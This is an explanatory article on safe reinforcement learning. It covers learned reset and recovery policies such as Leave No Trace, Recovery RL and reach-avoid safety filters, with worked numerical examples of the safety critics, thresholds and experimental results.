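# Learned reset and recovery policies for safe reinforcement learning

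## Why a learning agent may need a second policy

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns to make a sequence of decisions through trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train robots to walk and handle objects, among many other things. A physical robot that makes errors while learning can fall, break something, or end up somewhere it cannot get out of. One remedy is to give the robot a second controller that takes over when the robot is close to such a failure and returns it to a safe state.

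### How an agent learns from reward

At each step the agent is in some state $s$, which for a walking robot might be its joint angles, speed and position on the floor. It picks an action $a$, such as a set of motor torques, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward $r$. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns states into actions, and learning means changing that rule. In general the agent gets only observations and has to build its own internal state from them (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The usual simplification is that the observation reveals the state. The problem is then a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

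The agent's objective is the discounted return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

Two functions predict this return. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted return the agent can expect when it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return when the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$, even if $\pi$ would choose a different one, and then follows $\pi$. The advantage of the action is $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. The Q-value matters most for the methods described here because it can score an action before the agent takes it.

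An agent can also learn $Q$ for the best possible policy and then take the highest-scoring action in every state. Q-learning, the classic algorithm for this, provably converges to the right values, but only if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates this condition, which is hard for a robot to meet.

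Training usually comes in episodes. The agent starts in a state drawn from some initial distribution and acts for a fixed number of steps, and then the environment is reset. This takes no effort in a simulator, but in a laboratory somebody has to do it by hand or write a script for it. In *Simultaneously Learning Vision and Feature-based Control Policies for Real-world Ball-in-a-Cup* (2019), an episode lasted 25 seconds and the string kept wrapping around the robot and the cup, so the team wrote a script that moved the arm through positions chosen to untwist it. A script like this is already a crude second policy, and scripted resets are still in use. In *ENPIRE* (2026), where coding agents improve robot policies, the agent restores the scene after each success or failure by calling a series of tools, with ready-made manipulation skills for the contact-rich tasks.

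A hard reset is one performed by a person or the simulator, not by the agent itself. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Leave no Trace* that hard resets are the bottleneck for many physical tasks, because data collection stops while the robot waits for one.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

An on-policy method learns about a policy only from experience that the policy itself generated. An off-policy method can also learn from experience from other sources, such as an older version of the policy, a human operator or another controller.

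Murphy classifies SARSA as an on-policy algorithm and Q-learning as an off-policy one. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in $s'$, both algorithms move their estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r$ plus the discounted value of $s'$. They differ only in how they estimate that value. SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent takes it. So SARSA's target, unlike Q-learning's, depends on which policy chooses the next action.

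When two policies share control, the record of an episode contains actions that the learner never chose. An off-policy method can still learn from them, and Eysenbach and colleagues chose off-policy algorithms partly so that their two policies could share experience. An on-policy method has to drop those steps or reinterpret them. However, the $Q$ estimated by an off-policy method can be badly wrong in states the agent has not seen before, which are often the states where a warning would be most useful.

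### The robot and the ledge

Suppose a robot is learning to walk along a platform with a drop on one side, and it earns reward for moving forward. At first it doesn't know which movements are good, so some of its actions have to be random. If one action in ten is random, and a quarter of the available actions near the edge would carry it over, each step beside the edge has a 2.5% chance of ending in a fall. In 100 such steps, the chance of at least one fall is about 92%.

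The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) points out that no conventional exploration method is safe, because all of them choose actions partly at random. Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Taken literally, this would include the robot stepping off the ledge.

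The foot of a drop is an irreversible state if the robot cannot get back up without a hard reset. Irreversible states need not involve damage. In one of the simulated tasks that Eysenbach and colleagues used, the arm can knock a puck out of its workspace, which damages nothing but prevents any further useful practice. A violation is entry into a state that the designer has defined as unsafe, such as a fall or a collision. A robot that bumps a wall and walks on has committed a violation without reaching an irreversible state. Irreversibility is hard to establish by experiment, because a failed attempt to return shows only that the policy tested could not do it.

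A penalty in the reward, say −100 for a fall, has no effect until the robot has fallen, because it enters the agent's estimates only through the reward of a transition that the agent has executed. One fall may not be enough, because with a learning rate of 0.1 the first fall moves the estimate only a tenth of the way to its new target. In the simplest form of Q-learning, the lower value then spreads back one step at a time to the states that led to the fall. A neural network generalises, so the robot need not fall at every point along the edge, but it still needs some falls to generalise from. The exception is when knowledge of the danger comes from elsewhere, such as a simulator, recorded data or an existing controller.

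Penalties are also awkward to write. If the penalty is too small, the robot still falls occasionally, and if it is too large, the robot may learn to stand still. Complex tasks need many penalties, and these have exceptions. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot that should avoid hitting itself, except when clapping.

### The single-policy alternative

The standard alternative keeps one policy and takes safety out of the reward. A constrained Markov decision process has a cost alongside the reward, and the agent must keep the expected cost under a limit. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, set the cost to 1 when the agent enters the unsafe region and to 0 at every other step. The expected discounted cost is then a discounted probability of violation, and the whole problem fits in one line:

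$$\max_\pi\; V^\pi(d_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar V^\pi(d_0)\le\delta$$

Here $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $V^\pi$ is the value computed from rewards, $\bar V^\pi$ is the value computed from costs, and $\delta$ is the failure probability the designer will tolerate.

This formulation clearly defines a good final policy but offers less guidance on how to reach one. The most prominent solvers put a weight on the cost, raising it while the policy violates the limit and lowering it when the policy is well within the limit. This amounts to a self-tuning penalty, and unless the agent has another source of knowledge, it still learns the cost from violations. Wagener and colleagues note that such methods eventually produce a safe policy but guarantee nothing about the policies used during training. Other algorithms enforce the constraint at every update, but the computation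 this requires makes them hard to scale.

A single policy could in principle learn to step back from the ledge, since stepping back lowers its expected cost. But it would have to learn both walking and retreating from the same falls. A separate retreat policy can have a simpler objective and can come from another source, such as a controller that engineers already trust. The two approaches are not strictly rivals. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats safety constraints and action filtering as a single recurring theme.

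### Three origins of the idea

Hans and colleagues, most of them at Siemens, were interested in industrial plants, where an exploring agent could wreck expensive equipment. They called a transition fatal if its reward fell below a set threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy starting from it could guarantee to avoid a fatal transition. The second definition is needed because the reward can still be high when a fatal transition is already unavoidable, as happens in their test problem, a simplified gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but above half fuel a damaging vibration in the combustion chamber, called humming, grows at every step. With fuel at 0.95 and humming at 5, their equations give a reward of about 2.7, more than twice the long-run average of the best policy. If the controller cuts fuel immediately and keeps cutting, the next reward is about 0.1 and the one after that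 about −6.3, far below the fatal threshold of −1. Holding the fuel steady first makes the outcome worse.

Their remedy had two components. A safety function estimated the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took a given action and then handed over to a backup policy. The backup policy (a recovery policy, in the terms used here) led the system back to known, safe states. Where no trusted controller existed, they proposed learning one with a modified value function:

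$$Q^*_{\min}(s,a)=\min_{s'}\,\min\!\left[R^a_{s,s'},\ \max_{a'}Q^*_{\min}(s',a')\right]$$

An action's score here is the worst single future reward, rather than the sum of rewards used in ordinary Q-learning. The experiments tested one backup policy written by hand and another learned from 324 transitions recorded from a teacher. Exploration stayed safe with both. The learned policy was more cautious than necessary, so the agent explored less of the state space, but the data were still sufficient to find a policy that matched the optimum. The experiments used a deterministic simulation with two state variables, and the paper leaves high-dimensional problems open.

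Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most exploration algorithms with good guarantees assume an ergodic environment, in which some policy leads from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash, because no policy can fly it back afterward. They therefore defined safety by whether the agent can return to its starting state. An exploration policy is safe at a chosen level, such as 0.9, if an operator who recalled the agent at a random time could expect a return policy to bring it back with at least that probability.

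The definition applies safety to policies rather than individual states, because the same action can be harmless in one plan and ruinous in another. The return policy also cannot depend on information the agent lacks. Suppose there are two equally likely maps, and each has a way back through a different door. Going out is still a gamble, because the agent does not know which door to use.

Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore solved a stricter problem. They first computed the best return policy, with a deduction for uncertainty about the dynamics, and then the best exploration policy whose chance of return stayed above the required level. The agent repeats both calculations after every move. It can step outward because a way back exists, even if it never uses the return policy. They tested the method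 on grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

An agent needs to check that its next step is safe as well as that it can return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compared several explorers on a simulated rover beside a crater. One that checked only whether the next step was safe soon reached a place with no safe way out. Another checked only whether it could return, but its model treated every state as reachable, so this check did not rule out dangerous ground. The full method, which checked both, explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach.

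Han, Levine and Abbeel brought learned resets to robot manipulation in 2015 by training a sequence of forward and reset policies for a complex task, with the reset policies undoing what the forward policies had done. As Eysenbach and colleagues describe it, the reset policy took over after the forward policy had failed. This saves human labour but does little to prevent the failure. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, still uses this arrangement and credits it to the 2015 work. It moves an object into a bin and out again using two independent learners, each with its own policy, $Q$ function and reward.

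### The loop the methods share

Later methods combine a learned estimate of danger with a reset or recovery policy, and train that policy in the same environment as the task policy. The details differ considerably, but nearly all of these methods repeat the same four steps.

1. The task policy, which is the one learning the job, proposes an action.
2. A trigger judges the proposal, usually by comparing a learned estimate of danger, or of the chance of getting back, with a threshold.
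3. If the proposal passes, the robot executes it. If it fails, the second policy acts instead, for one step or for many. This is a takeover.
4. The result goes into the training data of one or both policies, and sometimes of the trigger too.

On the platform, the task policy proposes a long stride towards the edge. Before the robot takes the stride, the trigger estimates the robot's chance of recovering from it. The estimate is too low, so the second policy shifts the robot's weight back. A reset policy, as in Leave No Trace, then returns the robot to where episodes begin, while a recovery policy, as in Recovery RL, only brings it to safe ground nearby.

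The robot's observed behaviour follows a mixed policy, which combines the task policy and the second policy. This complicates the fourth step. The robot never made the long stride, so the data contain no fall to learn from, and the second policy produced the movement that did follow. Wagener and colleagues change the task policy's training data so that the attempt ends with a penalty when the second policy takes over. They can then pass the data to an ordinary on-policy algorithm.

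The approach is also circular when the second policy is itself a learner. The trigger depends on an estimate of what the second policy can recover from, and early in training that estimate is based on very little experience. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that an immature reset policy can miss a dangerous state, so their method still needs some hard resets.

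## Policies that return the agent to its starting state

Leave No Trace (Eysenbach et al.) trains a task policy and a reset policy together from scratch. The reset policy learns to return the agent to its starting state, along with a value function that estimates how well a reset would go from a given state. The algorithm uses that estimate to stop the task policy before it takes an irreversible action.

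Safety here means that the agent can return, as in the work of Moldovan and Abbeel, so a violation does not count as unsafe if the agent can still return afterwards.

### Two rewards and one pool of experience

The two policies control the same body and receive the same states, and differ only in their rewards. The task policy receives the task reward $r_f(s,a)$, while the reset policy receives $r_r(s)$, which is large in states where episodes tend to start. Someone has to write this reset reward for every new task. For a simulated walker, it combined the distance from the starting point, a term for standing upright and a penalty on effort. For an arm that pushes a puck to a goal, it was the task reward with the distance from the puck to the goal replaced by the distance from the puck to its starting place.

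An ideal reset policy could take the agent from any state back to the original distribution of starting states. An agent with such a policy would never need a hard reset.

The learning algorithm was DDPG, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their Q-values. DDPG is off-policy, so a step taken by either policy can help train both. For example, when the robot takes a step on its way back to the start, the reset reward measures how much closer the step brought it, and the task reward can score the same step as an example of walking.

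### One round of the algorithm

The trigger in Leave No Trace is the reset policy's own Q function. For each action $a$ that the task policy proposes in state $s$, the algorithm computes $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, the return the reset policy could expect if it took over after that action. The robot may take only actions in the set

$$\mathcal{E}^*=\{(s,a) : Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}\}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is a threshold that the designer picks. If the value is too low, the robot does not execute the action and the reset policy takes control at once. This is the early abort.

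The reset policy also takes over when the task policy has used up its steps without an abort. It then has a fixed number of steps to reach any of the states that the designer has defined as home. In the continuous-control experiments, these were the states with a reset reward above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the robot fails to reach one, the loop continues from wherever the robot is. The algorithm requests a hard reset only after $N$ failed reset episodes in a row.

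A larger $N$ allows more reset attempts before a hard reset. This helps when the reset policy fails only because it is not yet well trained, since another try will succeed. But when the robot is stuck at the foot of the drop, each extra try is an episode in which it learns nothing. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest setting $N$ according to how burdensome a hard reset is.

The method also assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from at least one of the reachable states with the highest task reward. Pushing a puck meets this condition, but cracking an egg does not because it can't be undone. A reset policy that worked perfectly would therefore prevent the agent from cracking the egg.

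### When Q is a probability of return

Eysenbach and colleagues offer the intuition that if the reset reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the probability that the reset will succeed. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) later give the derivation in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, for any system that should reach a target set without first entering a failure set.

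There are two ways to succeed from the current state. Either the system is already in the target set, or it is in neither set and will succeed from the next state. These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add. The probability of success $V$ therefore satisfies

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in the target set}\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is in the failure set}\\ \mathbb{E}[V(s')] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

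This has the same form as an ordinary value function with a reward of 1 on arrival, after which the episode ends. If a stride has a 90% chance of leaving the robot somewhere from which it is sure to return and a 10% chance of sending it over the edge, its Q-value is 0.9. With $Q_{\min}=0.4$, the robot may take the stride. If the chance of a fall were 70%, the Q-value would be 0.3 and the algorithm would block the stride.

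The derivation also assumes that the system eventually enters one set or the other. Fontanari and colleagues warn that if the system can stay outside both sets forever, the equation may have several solutions. This happens when a robot lies at the foot of the drop and nobody has labelled that place a failure. The next state is the same as the current one, so the equation reduces to $V=V$, which any number satisfies. The problem affects Leave No Trace because it has no labelled failure set.

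A discount factor solves this problem. With $\gamma=0.99$, the equation for the stuck robot becomes $V=0.99V$, which only zero satisfies. However, the value now mixes the probability of returning with the time it takes. A guaranteed return that takes 50 steps has a value of about 0.61, the same as a 61% chance of an immediate return. Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) train a similar discounted estimate in *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*, for an agent that alternates between a task policy and a reset policy, and caution that its output does not correspond to any real probability.

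A deadline is a cleaner solution. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, add the remaining time to the state. Not reaching the target before time runs out counts as a failure, so a stuck state gets a value of zero without discounting.

In most of their experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues scaled each step's reward to lie between 0 and 1, rather than using a reward of exactly 0 or 1. They set $\gamma=0.99$, so returns ranged from 0 to just under 100, and the default threshold of 10 was not a probability. For example, a robot that earns nothing until it gets home and 1 per step afterward has a value above 10 if it can get home within about 229 steps, and above 80 if it can get home within about 22. The actual reset rewards gave credit for partial progress, so the thresholds were looser than in this example.

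### Why the permitted region grows

$Q_{\text{reset}}$ evaluates the current reset policy, so the set of permitted actions changes as that policy learns. Suppose the robot can at first return only from within a metre of the start. Strides that would take it further have low values, so early aborts happen at about one metre. Each abort starts a reset episode there, near the limit of the distance from which the reset policy can return. As the reset policy practises, the values near that limit rise, so the task policy gets a little further before the next abort and the next reset episode starts further out.

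If the network overestimates the value of an untried action, the robot takes that action, whatever the true chance of return. To make this less likely, Eysenbach and colleagues trained an ensemble of Q-networks, each from a different random starting point. The networks tend to agree where there is plenty of data and to disagree where there is little. The designer then needs a rule for combining their estimates, and the paper compares three:

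- The optimistic rule aborts only if every estimate is below $Q_{\min}$.
- The realist rule aborts if the mean is below $Q_{\min}$.
- The pessimistic rule aborts if any estimate is below $Q_{\min}$.

Suppose five networks estimate the value of a stride at 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.56. With a threshold of 0.4, only the pessimistic rule aborts. With a threshold of 0.6, the pessimistic and realist rules both abort, and the optimistic rule lets the robot go ahead.

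The team expected optimism to improve exploration but cause more hard resets. In a gridworld (a toy environment of discrete squares), only the optimistic agent explored efficiently, and agents with the other two rules failed to solve the task at higher thresholds. In the continuous-control tasks, the choice of rule had little effect on hard resets or reward. The team infers that much of the benefit comes from less biased estimates in unfamiliar states, whichever rule combines them.

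Ensemble size mattered more, at least for the smallest sizes. On the puck-pushing task, the team varied it from 1 to 50 networks. With a single network, the agent failed to learn the task and still needed many hard resets. Beyond that, adding networks reduced hard resets slightly and left the reward unchanged. The default for the continuous tasks was 20 networks with the pessimistic rule.

### How many hard resets it saved

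The gridworld contained absorbing squares, which the agent could not leave without a hard reset. Most early aborts happened next to the starting square, where the task policy kept trying to step into a diagonally adjacent absorbing square. Raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78%, with little or no increase in the steps needed to solve the task. These figures are medians over 10 runs with different random seeds.

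A second grid had two goals with equal rewards, one of which was absorbing. The early aborts kept the task policy out of the absorbing goal, so it solved the task by reaching the goal it could leave.

Five simulated robot tasks followed. The first, ball in cup, is fully reversible, so it tests whether a reset policy is useful even when nothing can go wrong. The baseline agent ran its task policy continuously, without resets. Once it had the ball in the cup, it could collect the maximum reward by keeping the ball there, and it never learned to catch a ball that started below the cup. The Leave No Trace agent kept returning the ball to its hanging position, so it kept practising the catch.

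Eysenbach and colleagues mainly compared their agent with a conventional one that was given a hard reset after every episode. On the pusher task, their agent matched the conventional agent's final reward with half the hard resets, although it learned somewhat more slowly. On cliff cheetah, where a simulated running robot can go over the end of a 14-metre cliff, their agent used about a tenth as many hard resets and finished with a substantially higher reward. They suggest that early aborts helped the cheetah learn by keeping it out of places where it could only wait for a hard reset. A fall did not end the episode in these tasks, so an agent that fell early wasted the rest of it.

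These savings come from both the reset policy and early aborts. The conventional agent uses a hard reset every episode, whether or not anything went wrong, so any competent reset policy would remove some of them. The experiments with different thresholds better isolate the contribution of early aborts. In both tasks, lowering $Q_{\min}$ led to more hard resets. On pusher, raising it to 80 cut hard resets by 33% with almost no loss of reward. On cliff cheetah, a threshold of 10 prevented 69% of what the paper calls the conventional agent's early aborts. That agent has no early aborts, so the figure presumably refers to hard resets.

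Allowing more reset attempts also reduced hard resets. With one attempt, the pusher agent needed 64% fewer hard resets than conventional training. Four attempts reduced the number by a further factor of 2.5, to roughly a seventh of the conventional figure, while reducing the reward by less than 25%. On cliff cheetah, more attempts brought hard resets down to nearly zero with no loss of reward. The 64% reduction is somewhat hard to reconcile with the 50% reduction in the main pusher comparison, which allowed two attempts and should, if anything, have done better. The percentages are best read as rough, because each robot experiment had only five seeds and the team reported the median over the seeds that solved the task. In most experiments, all five did.

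### Aborts as a curriculum

In the peg insertion task, the team reversed the usual roles by having the reset policy put a peg into a small hole and the task policy take it out. Insertion is hard to learn by trial and error when the reward comes only once the peg is in, because random movements almost never get it there.

Training began with the peg already in the hole. The task policy started to pull it out, and an early abort stopped the task policy as soon as the estimated value of a reset fell too low. At first this happened close to the hole, so the reset policy had to correct only a small displacement. As the reset policy improved, the aborts happened further from the hole, which created a curriculum of increasingly difficult starting positions without anyone designing it.

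For comparison, the team trained an insertion policy alone and removed the peg from the hole by hand after every episode. In tests that began with the peg outside the hole, this policy never improved. The policy trained with early aborts solved the task, and its count of hard resets levelled off after about a million steps. Eysenbach and colleagues note that their method resembles reverse curriculum generation, which also starts near the goal and works outward. That technique requires placing the agent in any chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but hard in a laboratory.

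### What the method leaves unsolved

The authors concede that an agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. Early aborts reduce repeat visits, so the method suits dangers that are serious but survivable, and is of little use where the first failure destroys the robot.

The algorithm also treats all hard resets as equally bad, so a puck out of reach counts the same as a broken wine glass. The authors suggest giving each kind a different penalty, but did not try it.

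All the experiments took place in simulation, where the program can read the exact state and check whether the agent is back in its starting state. A real robot has to infer this from noisy sensors. Later work moved to hardware. In *Don't Start From Scratch* (2022), real robots alternated between a task controller and a reset controller, but they still needed a small number of manual resets to get out of certain states.

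### Returning by a deadline

Engineers who have a robot's equations of motion can work out where the dangers are before it moves. *Back to Base* (Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) uses this knowledge to return an agent to its starting state by a set time. In one example, a drone must reach its dock before its battery runs out.

They start from a target set, where the agent should end up, and a failure set that it must never enter. They then treat the problem as a game against the disturbances acting on the system, such as wind. The states from which the controller can win, whatever the disturbance does, form the reach-avoid set. Let $\ell(x)$ be a function that is zero or positive exactly when $x$ is in the target, and $g(x)$ one that is negative exactly when $x$ is in the failure set. Written loosely, the value of being in state $x$ at time $t$ is

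$$V(x,t)=\min_{\text{disturbance}}\ \max_{\text{control}}\ \min\Big\{\ell(x_{\text{end}}),\ \min_{\tau} g(x_\tau)\Big\}$$

where $x_{\text{end}}$ is the state at the deadline and $\tau$ runs over all times until then. The score of a trajectory is its worst moment, much as in the value function that Hans and colleagues proposed in 2008. If $V$ is zero or positive, the agent can be home at the deadline without entering the failure set on the way. This is a yes-or-no answer for the worst case, whereas the value function of Fontanari and colleagues gives a probability.

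The usual way to apply such a function is to follow the control that maximises it, which takes the system to the target as fast as possible. A learning agent that did this would go straight home and never practise. Begzadić and colleagues instead use $V$ in a safety filter, a program that sits between the task policy and the motors. At each instant the filter looks for the action $u$ closest to the one the task policy proposed:

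$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{task}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\min_{d}\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)\ \ge\ -\alpha(V)$$

Here $f$ gives the system's motion under control $u$ and disturbance $d$. The left side of the constraint is the rate at which $V$ changes under the worst disturbance. On the right, $\alpha$, an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, limits how fast the agent may use up its safety margin. With $\alpha(V)=2V$, for example, the margin may shrink by at most 1 per second when it is 0.5, by at most 0.1 per second when it is 0.05, and not at all when it is zero.

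Early in an episode, the agent has plenty of time to return, and the filter may leave most actions unchanged. As the deadline approaches, the agent can return in time from fewer states, so the filter corrects its actions more strongly. This change is gradual, whereas in Leave No Trace the takeover happens at a single moment. For many systems, the filter's calculation is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve fast enough to control a robot.

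The paper proves that this use of $V$ is legitimate. Such filters are usually based on control barrier functions, which have to be smooth, but $V$ can have kinks where its gradient does not exist. The paper therefore defines a weaker kind of barrier function that allows kinks and shows that $V$ qualifies. It also shows that a permissible action exists at almost every point of the reach-avoid set.

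The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The designer must know the dynamics $f$, and they must be Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in state produces only a proportionately small change in motion. Impacts, such as a foot striking the ground, can break this condition.
- Disturbances must stay within a known bounded set.
- For a guarantee that covers early arrival, the agent must be able to stay in the target once it gets there, as a drone can in its dock.

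The classical method computes $V$ on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, four state variables need 100 million grid points and six need a trillion. Hoshino and Nakahira put the practical limit at four or five dimensions unless the problem has special structure.

The test system was a simulated cartpole with four state variables, in which the agent moves a cart along a track to swing a hinged pole upright. Both ends of the track were unsafe, as was a band of pole angles on one side, so the agent could safely swing the pole up only clockwise. By the end of each 15-second episode, the cart had to be in a short stretch of track left of centre, with both the cart and the pole nearly still. Begzadić and colleagues trained the task policy with soft actor-critic, a common off-policy algorithm, and averaged the results over five seeds.

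| Training method | Trajectories with a violation | Where episodes ended |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 99.437% | Scattered |
| Filter that only avoids unsafe states | 0.563% | Scattered |
| Reach-avoid filter, hard reset after each episode | 0.070% | At or near the target |
| Reach-avoid filter, no hard resets | 0.000% | At or near the target |

The percentages match counts of 1,412, 8, 1 and 0 out of 1,420 trajectories. If those are the real counts, the avoid-only and reach-avoid filters differ in safety by only a few episodes. The reach-avoid filter's clear advantage is that it brings the cart back. In the last condition, each episode began where the previous one had ended, and the agent still learned to swing the pole up.

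All four agents earned similar rewards, but the comparison covers only the first 10 seconds of each episode, because the filtered agent needs time at the end to return to its starting state and earns little reward while doing so. In this set-up, returning takes up to a third of the robot's time. The unsafe regions had no physical effect in the simulator, so violations were only logged. The paper does not compare the filter with a learned reset policy such as Leave No Trace, and it lists comparisons with other methods as future work.

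They also plan to replace the grid with a neural network, which would allow more dimensions, and to update it online when the dynamics are partly unknown. On a similar problem, Hoshino and Nakahira have since learned the probability of a timely, safe arrival for a drifting car with eight state variables, including the remaining time, but their training still uses the equations of motion. Fontanari and colleagues learn from sampled transitions instead. In tests on systems as complex as a simulated hopping robot, they found their estimates more accurate and less conservative than worst-case ones when the disturbances were random. Their method evaluates a fixed policy and does not train one to return. It also gets its examples of failure by running that policy from randomly chosen states, which is easy only in a simulator.

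## Policies that return the agent to nearby safe states

Suppose the robot on the platform has walked ten metres and starts to lose its balance. A reset policy would take it back to the start, although it only needs to steady itself. The trip back takes time, and the task policy must then cover the same ten metres again before it can practise the next stride. In some tasks, such as cracking an egg, a full return is impossible.

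*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) credits Leave No Trace as an inspiration but considers full resets impractical or inefficient in many settings. Its recovery policy only has to bring the agent to a nearby state from which a violation is unlikely, and the task policy then resumes.

A recovery policy only requires the designer to label violations, whereas a reset policy needs a reward that describes the states to return to. Bista considers recovery policies especially useful when it is easier to tell safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour than to recognise the best way to do the task. The labels have to cover everything that matters, though. Recovery RL treats an agent stuck somewhere harmless as perfectly safe because no violation lies ahead, whereas the reset policy's value function in Leave No Trace would be low there. A recovery policy also leaves the agent wherever the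 danger ended, so Recovery RL still uses a hard reset at the end of every episode and after every violation.

### Learning to predict violations

The only safety signal in Recovery RL is a number $c_t$, which is 1 if the state $s_t$ is a violation and 0 otherwise. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose a binary signal because it is easier to provide than a graded cost. A violation ends the episode.

From this signal the algorithm learns a safety critic, which estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

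$$Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c_t+\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,c_{t+1}+\gamma_{\text{risk}}^2\,c_{t+2}+\cdots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is separate from the task reward's discount factor. If it were 1, the critic would estimate the probability that the agent ever commits a violation, because an episode can contain at most one violation. The policy $\pi$ in the formula is the mixed policy, so the estimate accounts for later takeovers by the recovery policy. A high value means the agent is in danger even with that help.

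The critic learns from single steps by means of a Bellman equation, which expresses the risk now in terms of the risk one step later:

$$Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

The factor $(1-c_t)$ removes the future term once a violation has happened.

Take $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.8$, which the team used in one of its navigation tasks. The robot makes a stride that the critic currently rates at 0.10. It stays upright but lands close to the edge, where the critic rates the next action at 0.50. The stride itself was not a violation, so $c_t=0$ and the target for the update is

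$$0+(1-0)\times 0.8\times 0.50=0.40$$

The training loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(0.10-0.40)^2=0.045$. If the critic were a table with a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate would move a tenth of the way to the target, from 0.10 to 0.13. If the robot had already fallen, $c_t$ would be 1 and the target would be 1, whatever came next.

In practice the critic is a neural network. The team trained two copies of it and used the higher of their estimates, to reduce the chance of underestimating a danger. The team also trained the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations before the task policy started.

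### Choosing which policy acts

A threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ divides all combinations of state and action into a safe set and a recovery set:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{safe}}=\{(s,a): Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\le\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}\},\qquad \mathcal{T}_{\text{rec}}=\text{everything else}$$

The robot executes the task policy's proposed action if that action is in the safe set. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot would still take the stride in the example after the first update, when the estimate is 0.13. If the target stayed at 0.40, the estimate would cross the threshold on the eleventh update.

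The test covers both the state and the action, so the algorithm can block an unsafe action while the robot is still in a safe state. Thananjeyan and colleagues also describe a simpler variant that rates only states, but it could not start a recovery until the robot was already in an unsafe state.

The task policy proposes an action at every step, even during a takeover, and regains control as soon as a proposed action passes the safety check. In Leave No Trace, by contrast, the reset policy keeps control until the agent returns to an initial state or the reset attempt reaches its step limit.

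The discount factor and the threshold together limit how early a takeover can begin. If a violation is certain $k$ steps from now, a perfect critic outputs $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$ for the current action. With a discount factor of 0.8, this is 0.33 at five steps and 0.26 at six, so a threshold of 0.3 gives at most five steps' warning. In the maze task, the team used a discount factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, which give at most two. A larger discount factor would give earlier warnings, but the team found that raising it too far spreads high risk estimates over so many states that safe and unsafe ones become hard to tell apart.

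### Two ways to build the recovery policy

The aim of the recovery policy is to make $Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}$ as low as possible. Thananjeyan and colleagues built it in two ways.

The model-free version is a network that takes a state and outputs one action. Training uses gradient descent on the critic, as in DDPG. The algorithm finds the small change to the action that would lower the critic's estimate and adjusts the network's weights to move the output in that direction. Once trained, the policy chooses an action in a single pass through the network. The policy learns only from the critic, so if the critic wrongly rates an action as safe, training will push the policy towards that action.

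The model-based version first learns a model of the dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then plans. At every step of a takeover, the planner imagines many sequences of actions and scores each one by adding up the critic's estimates along the predicted path:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{H}\hat Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(\hat s_{t+i},a_{t+i})$$

Here $\hat s$ is a predicted state and $H$ is the planning horizon, which ranged from 5 to 15 steps. For the tasks without images, the planner sampled 400 action sequences, kept the best 40 and repeated this for five rounds. The robot executes only the first action of the best sequence, and the planner starts again at the next step.

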